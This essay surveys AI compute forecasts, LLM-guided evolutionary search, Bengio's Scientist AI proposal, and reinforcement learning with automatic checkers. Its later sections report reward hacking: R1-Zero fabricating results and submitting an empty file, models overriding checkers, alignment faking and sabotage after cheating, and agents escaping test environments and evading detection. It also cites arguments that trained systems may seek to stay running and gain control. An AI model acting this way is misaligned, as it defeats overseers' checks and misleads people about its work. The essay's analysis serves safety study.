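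Shulman and Bostrom count only the last billion years of evolution, because nervous systems are younger than that and engineers with electricity don't need to evolve a metabolism. They count neurons instead of animals, because testing a brain design probably means simulating the brain as it develops and learns. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to include other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and get 10²⁵.

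To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run these neurons 10⁹ times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore 10³⁴ times the cost of simulating one neuron at normal speed, and that cost depends on the level of detail:

| How the computer models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to rerun evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons at once | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
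| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The top figure matches their inputs, but the bottom one appears to be a mistake, because their inputs give a minimum of about 10³⁴. Reaching 10³¹ would require simulating a neuron with 0.001 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the least demanding model they mention needs.

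The correction strengthens the authors' conclusion that even a century of progress wouldn't be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, speeds would increase about 10¹⁵-fold in a century, just enough to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection is for things other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution has no way to use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one. Intelligence also has disadvantages, such as slower development in childhood and a brain that needs more energy, so selection often works against it. An engineer could select for intelligence directly,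 with a series of gradually harder tests.

Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements could reduce the computing power needed by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", but they can't say how many. A saving of five orders would cut the requirement from 10³⁴ FLOP/s to 10²⁹, which is still far beyond any computer. A saving of 25 would cut it to 10⁹, which a cheap phone can manage. They doubt that the saving would be large enough to make the method practical, but they can't rule it out from this estimate.

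They also leave out the computing power needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. A simple artificial world might be enough, or even better than a realistic one, since its designers could make it reward reasoning. If the world had to be accurate down to its particles, no computer could run it. Robots in the real world would make the simulation unnecessary, but they couldn't live faster than animals do, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

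### Whether evolution was lucky

All these figures rest on the assumption that evolution would produce intelligence again. That it did so once is weak evidence. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened almost everywhere. This is called an observation selection effect. If humans owe their existence to that much luck, a programmer might have to rerun evolution on vast numbers of simulated planets.

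Animals that aren't our ancestors provide better evidence, because nothing guarantees that an intelligent species will find other clever animals around it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. So evolving a fairly clever animal from a primitive nervous system was probably not extremely hard. But the shared ancestor already had neurons, whose evolution may have been lucky, and no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence.

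The timing of evolution on Earth also gives a little evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose intelligence requires several steps that would each usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap between the last step and the end. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests that there were only a few such steps. In one version of this model with seven steps, only 21% of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one of the steps happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

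Under a different approach to observation selection, people should, other things being equal, favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This approach implies that intelligence almost certainly evolves fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. They think the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not refute it.

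Ahuja and Schmidt report Ege Erdil's attempt to estimate the effect of this luck. It could multiply the computing power needed to rerun evolution by up to a million, or it might make no difference if the abilities that matter all appeared in the past ten million years.

### Cotra's estimate and its critics

Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in a 2020 report that forecast when the computing needed for transformative AI would become affordable. By transformative, Cotra meant having at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The report compared AI training with several biological processes, and evolution was the most expensive. It assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm:

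10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom estimated a speed. A computer running at their corrected minimum of 10³⁴ FLOP/s would do about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in a year, so the two estimates nearly agree. They aren't fully independent, since both multiply a rough count of small animals by a guess about their brains, but one counts worms and the other counts insects.

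Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that brains need an environment to respond to. To simulate a program learning Go, a computer has to keep track of the board as well as the program. Simulating the environment could take very little computation or an enormous amount. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But if each of the 10²¹ animals needed a computer of that size to simulate its surroundings, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and simulating the brains would account for very little of it.

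Other critics have replaced Cotra's method. One blogger estimated that simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Erdil started with the solar energy that reaches Earth and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. After rough reductions for waste, he got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt used the same solar energy but assumed that nature turns it into computation about as efficiently as a human body does. This lowered the figure to 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's.

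Some of these people are answering different questions. Erdil's method estimates the most computing evolution could have done, but people might need more than that to repeat evolution on a computer, because simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10% of the weight in the forecast and treated it as a loose upper limit.

### What a million emulations' computers could do

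Suppose the world builds enough computers to run a million emulated people, using 20,000 H100 chips for each. An H100 manages about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, roughly 15 times its speed on detailed models of neurons. In a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the computers could do:

10⁶ emulations × 20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6 × 10³² FLOP

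Even 20 billion chips, more than two for every person alive, would need about 160 million years to perform the 10⁴¹ FLOP required to repeat evolution. A reckless developer who took over all of them still couldn't get intelligence by blind search.

A more efficient search might succeed. The job would take about 1,600 years if engineers could cut the computation required by five orders of magnitude, and about six days if they could cut it by ten. Shulman and Bostrom consider both reductions possible, so the danger from this method depends almost entirely on the size of the reduction, which nobody knows.

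A developer would probably have better uses for the chips than rerunning evolution. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the 20,000 chips for a single emulation could do about 6,000 times as much in a year. Emulation hardware could therefore be very useful to a careless AI company even if it had far less computing power than rerunning evolution would take.

### How much hardware contributed to recent progress

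Cotra's forecast also provides some evidence on whether hardware or better methods have driven AI forward. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecast's assumptions with what happened. The forecast used "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

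Most of Cotra's error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Each year, developers had 3.6 times as much physical computing as the year before, fairly close to what Cotra expected. They also used it 3.0 times as efficiently, when Cotra had expected 1.3 times. Over five years, these rates multiply the amount of computing by about 600 and its efficiency by about 240. Cotra had based the efficiency estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task that left less room for improvement than the most advanced AI did. Putting the observed growth rates into a later version of the model moves its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

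If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would gain eight orders of magnitude in about eight years. That wouldn't necessarily be enough to rerun evolution, because part of this growth comes from better ways to train neural networks, which may not reduce the computing needed to simulate insects. Physical computing alone would take about 14 years to grow that much, even if companies could keep increasing their spending at the recent rate.

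Bostrom's worry therefore needs some adjustment, because developers have found much better algorithms and haven't simply replaced insight with hardware. But better algorithms don't remove the danger he describes, since a developer can make training three times as efficient without learning anything about the resulting system's goals.

### Evolution guided by language models

Evolutionary search has become far less blind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. To pack circles into a square as tightly as possible, for example, a mathematician supplies one program that produces a valid packing and another that scores it. A language model suggests changes to the first program. The system runs each new version, scores it, and puts the best ones back into the pool for more changes. *New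 Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses the same approach to fill grids with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. The paper explains that AlphaEvolve doesn't train the model on the problem. AlphaEvolve relies on what the model has already learned about programming.

The system often evolves a method for finding the answer instead of the answer itself. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), this lets people use the language model, which takes a lot of computing power, to design a search that ordinary computers can then run many times with little computation.

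The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, along with variants of matrix multiplication and a few practical problems at Google. FunSearch, an earlier system based on the same idea, had succeeded on only four mathematical problems. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the code for its Gemini AI models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That suggests the piece probably accounted for about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends as much on training as Google, but small compared with the threefold yearly gains in efficiency.

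*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) takes the idea further by evolving the coding agents themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. An agent modifies its own software to produce a new agent, which then attempts a set of real programming problems. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents as starting points for further changes. Two comparisons suggest that both the self-modification and the archive matter. The results didn't keep improving when one fixed agent made all the changes, and the system made very little progress when it dropped the archive and always modified the latest agent.

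*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. A mediocre agent can therefore still be worth developing if it leads to better ones. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives more of the work to language-model agents, which persist through the search and design and run experiments.

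### Whether a trained model supplies the missing efficiency

A language model avoids some of the waste that Shulman and Bostrom describe. It can rule out certain changes that would stop a program from running, and try changes that helped similar programs. Suppose an improvement requires ten particular characters, each from a set of 100. Random typing would produce them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A model that finds the improvement in 100 attempts reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 10¹⁸. This exaggerates the real reduction, because many different changes might help and evolution can build up an improvement gradually. But it shows how prior knowledge can help more than any plausible increase in hardware.

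*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines how such systems find their improvements. It covers 121 runs from four systems using five language models. Each run lasted 100 rounds and was devoted to one of 16 problems in mathematics or competitive programming. The best program at the end was typically four to six changes away from the original, so the models could make large improvements in a few steps.

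For 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, the team also gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical retry achieved 76% of the original score. So much of the improvement came from what the model could do with the prompt rather than from one lucky change.

But the searches were still wasteful. About 30% of the lines of code they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Much of the models' work was adjusting numbers, which simpler software can do. When the team applied an ordinary tuning method with 24 trials to programs from the middle of the mathematics runs, it matched or beat the final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one case, the evolutionary run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an earlier program from the same run gave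 0.886.

The repeated code appeared with all five models, so a better model might not fix it. Bringing in outside software was the most helpful kind of change relative to how often the models tried it, but the team found only 104 examples, and the automatic labels were least reliable for this category. If the result holds up, some of the gains came from code that people had already written.

The models can propose sensible changes because they trained on human text and code, which record what people have learned. A developer who uses one can get by with less insight because other people supplied it. Bostrom feared a different substitution, of computing power for insight, which would take much more computing. The search also doesn't have to rerun evolution, because it starts with a model that can already program.

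It doesn't follow that anyone can evolve a general intelligence this way. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says users have to provide working code and the measures the system uses to judge changes to it. A packing of circles is easy to score, but nobody has a quick and reliable test of general intelligence, let alone of good motives. Even narrow tests can mislead. On the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, improving the public score without doing as well on hidden tests. On one problem, a system improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

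A project with a good test may not need many computers, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers a free, open system of the same kind and reports a good balance of quality and cost using models that anyone can download. Bostrom expected small projects to benefit from cheap hardware, and they can also benefit from trained models that others paid for.

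## Whether predictive models and automatic checkers open the way to large-scale reinforcement learning

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs without changing the language model that proposes them. A developer with a model that suggests solutions and a program that scores them could also use the scores to train the model. This is reinforcement learning, and AI companies already do it on a large scale.

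Predictive models and automatic checkers also appeal to people who want safer AI. Some of them favour base models, which learn only by prediction. They favour automatic checkers because nobody has to take a checked answer on trust.

### Why prediction might be safer than reward

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who has to predict how their own team will do. The footballer could make the prediction come true by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. This wouldn't work if they had to predict last season's results from partial records.

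Training by prediction compares a model's output with a fixed set of data and adjusts the model to reduce the errors, so the model can't improve its score by changing the data. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards results, so it favours systems that are good at bringing them about.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three properties: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, for example. In their view, a model that only matches the patterns of human text becomes goal-directed only when somebody trains it further or gives it a goal in its instructions. They think an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

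Prediction may not be so different. People write to persuade, to sell and sometimes to deceive, so a model that imitates their writing can imitate those aims too. Bengio accepts this and doesn't consider ordinary base models safe.

A prediction can also affect the event it describes. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money, causing it to fail. If the system forecasts survival, the bank may survive. Both forecasts would be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. Training might also give the system goals by accident, even if nothing rewarded them.

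### Bengio's Scientist AI

In a 2025 paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a system called Scientist AI to deal with these problems. It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weighs them by how well they explain the data. A question-answering system then uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. For example, it might estimate a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. It keeps no memory from one question to the next and has no goals of its own.

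To avoid imitating people, the system learns from records of who said what. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the training data records that the website made the claim, and the system separately estimates whether it is true. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of running code count as facts about the world. The system would therefore try to explain a sentence like "I must not let them switch me off" as it would any other human behaviour, rather than copy it.

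When a forecast affects events, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence. The later safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), lets separate software choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, using rules that people can inspect.

The safety case also tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Its main result is an upper limit:

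chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into groups that do about equally well on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the predictor gives false reassurance on 40 separate safety questions, and a random predictor has a 50% chance of doing so on each. *R* would be about one in a trillion. If training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most about one in a billion.

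Those numbers are invented, and the safety case doesn't establish real ones. The 40 errors might also share a cause, such as a single false belief or hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal capable of causing them all would be rare and that nothing in training would reward it. But random networks almost never predict well, so nobody can collect a sample of those that do and count the dangerous ones. The result is useful mainly because it identifies what researchers would have to establish.

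Nobody has built the full system. The safety case lists requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but doesn't supply a method. For the short term, the 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing leading model to predict what could go wrong with a user's request, so the careful route would start with a model from the companies whose methods worry Bengio.

### When somebody carries out the answers

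One objection is that a good predictor becomes part of an agent once somebody acts on its answers. For example, a trader could write a program that lists 1,000 possible trades, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to make money, carries out the best one, reports the result to the predictor and repeats the process. Together, the program and the predictor form a system that pursues profit, even though the predictor alone does not.

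Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of loop and warn that a user could build one without realising it, or deliberately, perhaps for military or economic purposes. They also acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of reward. If gaining power or avoiding shutdown makes a plan more likely to succeed, a search for likely plans may select that plan.

The proposed solution is to keep the goal in ordinary, readable code and use the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how likely a specified harm is both if it gives the answer and if it says nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that giving this answer would cause the harm, so the system refuses.

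This would be an advantage for a careful user. The trader could read the program's objective and ask an honest predictor what might go wrong. By contrast, an agent trained by reward may have goals that its developers can't identify.

A careless user could remove the guardrail, because it is part of the software around the predictor. The 2025 paper therefore says technical measures won't be enough without security, laws and international treaties. How well any of these would work depends on who can get a copy of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't rule out agents built on top of an honest predictor. Their safety case doesn't cover the safety of such agents or misuse of the predictor.

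LawZero is itself developing agentic versions of its predictive AI, according to its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and the demand for them is obvious. Critics of the proposal also argue that a system that can't run its own experiments will learn about causes more slowly than one that can, and companies may not accept that disadvantage.

### How a checker makes rare successes common

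Developers can start large-scale reinforcement learning with a base model and a checker, without waiting for Scientist AI. They collect questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result. The model tries each question several times. The checker scores each attempt one if it is correct and zero if it isn't, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. The developers then repeat the process with the improved model.

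The checker can recognise a correct answer but can't supply one, so the model has to find the first correct answers itself. The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much this matters. It used 16 attempts per question and 512 attempts per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts altogether. If the model's success rate never improved, the results would be:

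| | Success rate of 1 in 100 | Success rate of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer in 16 attempts | 15% | 1 in 62.5 million |
| Correct answers expected per training step | 5 | 0.0000005 |
| Correct answers expected in the whole run | 53,000 | 0.005 |

If the model's success rate is 1 in 100, training has correct answers to reinforce from the first step, and they become more common as the model improves. If the rate is one in a billion, the whole run would probably end without a single correct answer. Even with 100 times as many computers, the chance of seeing one would be only about 40%.

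DeepSeek's training method compares each attempt with the others on the same question. It scores an attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

If one attempt in 16 is correct, its score is nearly 4, while each wrong attempt gets about −0.25. The rare success therefore has a large effect on the model. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

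### What DeepSeek did with a base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first showing it examples of how people reason through problems. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem increased this to 86.7%.

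The model's responses became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had written examples of this for the reward training, but longer and more careful attempts were more often correct. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for its reinforcement learning: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Most of the training data was used before this stage, when the base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek says this material contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

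This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than anyone has for brain maps. But it doesn't show that people on a careful route helped a careless one, because DeepSeek made the base model itself. AI companies have commercial reasons to train base models whether or not anybody thinks prediction is safe. A safety project could still help them by training a better base model than theirs, but a worse one would probably make little difference.

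Training by prediction can also pass on the results of training by reward. DeepSeek used R1-Zero and later versions to generate correct solutions, then trained other models to imitate them. It also noticed that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train a model purely by prediction and still give it habits that another company's model learned through reward.

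### Whether reward training adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reward-trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't. They gave both kinds of model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

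For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. Reward training then raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but even with 256 attempts it can no longer solve the second problem, while it is almost certain to solve the first.

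The base models could solve hard problems by reasoning, not just by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems in a set of school-level maths questions and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model answered correctly, and for 23 of 25 with the reward-trained model. They concluded that the reward training of the time mostly made existing abilities easier to use, but thought larger-scale training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might do more.

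Others think reward training can already add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn the parts of a hard problem separately and then combine them in ways the base model never did. Suppose a problem has three steps and the base model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. It will get all three right about once in a billion attempts, so training on the whole problem is hopeless. If rewarding each step separately raises its success rate to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 73% of the time.

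*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities if the problems are put in a suitable order. According to the paper, a model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its ability, but it produces no correct attempts at them to reward. Easier problems can prepare it for these. The training data therefore needs to include problems the model can sometimes solve, and harder ones it will be able to solve as it improves.

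These results are compatible if they come from different kinds of training. For spillover, it matters more that both sides start with a capable base model. If reward training only draws out existing abilities, then whoever makes the base model has supplied most of what a user needs. A user with a checker might not need to train the model, because they could run it 256 times and keep the correct answer. If reward training also creates new abilities, a weaker base model could be enough to start with.

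### Proof checkers and step-by-step grading

The choice of checker determines which abilities a developer can reward. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. People can therefore rely on the proof without trusting the person or program that wrote it. Bengio's safety case would use proven statements as facts for the same reason.

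A proof checker can also score attempts in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used maths questions with known final answers and excluded proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. With a proof checker, a developer doesn't need to know the answer in advance, so any formally stated theorem can become a training problem. The checker can mark millions of attempts by the same standard, however well they are written. But it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a model could earn a reward by proving a badly written statement that happens to be trivial.

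Step-by-step grading is valuable for similar reasons. A checker that grades only the final answer gives zero to a solution that goes wrong in the last of ten steps, and full marks to a lucky guess. Grading each step shows people where the mistake is and catches the bad reasoning behind the guess. It also lets a developer reward partial progress, which could turn a problem with a one-in-a-billion chance of success into three problems with a one-in-1,000 chance each.

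The difficulty is getting a reliable grader. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade final answers or individual steps in reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit the graders' mistakes during large-scale training. When training the later model R1, it did use them to grade more subjective qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. More training on those scores seemed to encourage cheating.

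A successful Scientist AI could remove this obstacle. In the 2026 design, one part proposes the statements that make up an argument, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. The predictor would therefore work as a step-by-step grader, even in subjects such as medicine or business where no program can check the answer. A company could use it to reward an agent for plans that the predictor rated likely to succeed. Training would then push the agent toward plans that fooled the predictor, and the safety case doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions. Still, if the predictor were as honest as its designers hope, it would be a much better source of rewards than the learned graders DeepSeek rejected. This could be the proposal's most important spillover, because AI companies already have base models but lack a reliable way to check most real-world work.

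### Whether reward training produces cheating

A checker rewards whatever passes the check. If a model finds an honest solution once in 1,000 attempts and fakes a pass once in 50, about 95% of the rewarded attempts will be fakes, and training will make faking more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models found some exploits by chance and then used them more and more because they earned rewards.

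Cheating learned on one task can also spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models in an environment where they could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. The models were then more likely to cheat on a different set of programming problems, by writing code that handled only the visible tests. One model, Qwen3-8B, cheated 3% of the time before reinforcement learning and 17% after. However, all the models had first learned from examples written by another system, and that stage also increased cheating.

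*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks with tempting shortcuts. In one task, a model had to prepare data, train a small prediction program and report how well it worked. R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that the script never opened the trained program. It then made up plausible results and submitted an empty file.

R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 10.0–18.5%), compared with 0.6% (0.1–2.6%) for DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman considers it strong evidence that heavy reward training is associated with more cheating, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, calls it suggestive evidence about a single model family.

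The comparison can't show whether R1-Zero cheated because of its rewards or because of the other training it missed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 also had some reinforcement learning, after a stage of learning from examples. R1-Zero had neither the examples nor any training in how to treat users.

Two of Thaman's other results suggest that reward training doesn't inevitably produce cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't cheat at all on the standard tasks, although Thaman says their training included reinforcement learning. Developers can also make cheating harder. When Thaman hid the grading files, protected the checking code and verified more of the steps, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models succeeded.

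But on harder versions of the tasks, the two Claude models cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. Neither increase is significant on its own, but no model cheated less on the harder tasks, and R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. The shortcuts were the same, but an honest solution typically took 23 actions instead of 12. A model that looks honest on easy work may therefore be less honest on difficult work, which is also the hardest for people to check.

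Researchers don't know whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that they cheat in more sophisticated ways but reports mixed results on how often they do it. If they cheated just as often but in more sophisticated ways, developers might notice less of the cheating.

### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

The greater worry is that a model that learns to cheat will also learn to behave badly in other ways. Thaman summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. In some tests, the model then pretended to share its developers' aims or behaved in ways that resembled sabotage. Anthropic found that some precautions reduced these effects.

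Two other experiments in the summary got similar results without reinforcement learning. In one, researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it then behaved badly on unrelated requests. In the other, they trained models on examples of harmless cheating, which sometimes led to unrelated harmful behaviour. So imitation can also produce wider misbehaviour if the examples are bad enough. This supports Bengio's doubts about ordinary language models but weakens any claim that prediction is safe simply because it doesn't use rewards.

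Bengio's own explanation, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, combines the two causes. He wrote it in September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals and usually want to stay alive. Developers then reward them in three ways:

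- for reasoning that leads to correct answers;
- for completing tasks with software tools or by dealing with people;
- for behaviour that human raters, or AI systems trained to predict their ratings, approve of.

The last kind of training is supposed to make models safer, but Bengio points out that raters can be flattered or deceived. He also argues that a system trained to achieve goals may act to stay in operation and gain control, because both are useful for almost any goal. He expects such behaviour to become more serious as models improve, unless developers change their training methods.

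Bengio presents these as hypotheses, and they fit the incidents fairly well. But the incidents don't show how much each cause contributed, because the models were trained with both imitation and rewards. The Claude results suggest that the details of training matter a great deal. Rewards for finishing a task can encourage cheating, but other training, possibly including rewards for honest conduct, can suppress most of it on tasks that aren't too hard.

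Even a careless company has some reason to prevent cheating, since a model that fakes its test results is a worse product. The company has much less reason to look for cheating that its customers would never notice.

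## Which resources can be kept from careless users

A careless company can use a base model, a brain map or a data centre only if it can get one. Even then it may have to do a lot of work to turn the resource to a new purpose, and the owner may be able to take it back. Roughly, the main shared inputs compare like this:

| Resource | Can its owner refuse access? | How easily can someone repurpose it? | Can anyone take it back? |
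|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Partly; smuggling and rental weaken the controls | Very easily | Rented chips, yes; sold chips, rarely |
| Scientific data | Yes, until publication | Often with difficulty | No, once others have copies |
| Trained models | Yes, but similar open models follow within months | Easily | Online access, yes; downloaded copies, no |
| Ideas | Sometimes, for a few years | Depends on what it costs to try them | No |
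| Skilled people | Mostly by employing them | Easily; they change jobs | No, though their knowledge goes out of date |

### Chips

Few companies can make the best AI chips, which gives governments a way to restrict access to them. The United States limits what the American chip designer Nvidia can sell to China, and its Chinese rival Huawei has had trouble making up the shortfall. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. Using Huawei's chip sales, they then estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000–141,000). The world's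 largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye attribute the lag of Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's to export controls.

At 20,000 H100s per emulated person, Horinger could run about four people and Colossus 2 about 57. But Horinger could repeat GPT-3's training in a few hours. Controls on chips can keep someone well behind the leaders, but a method that once needed too much compute for them will eventually run on their hardware.

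Many restricted chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the computers at Huawei's Horinger site use 170 megawatts. If the two figures measure power in the same way, the smuggled chips use about nine times as much.

Some of the evidence of smuggling comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The gap isn't all smuggling. China counts where a product was made and Taiwan counts where it went, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each,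 and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers are that expensive.

Even so, smuggling probably can't close the gap. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

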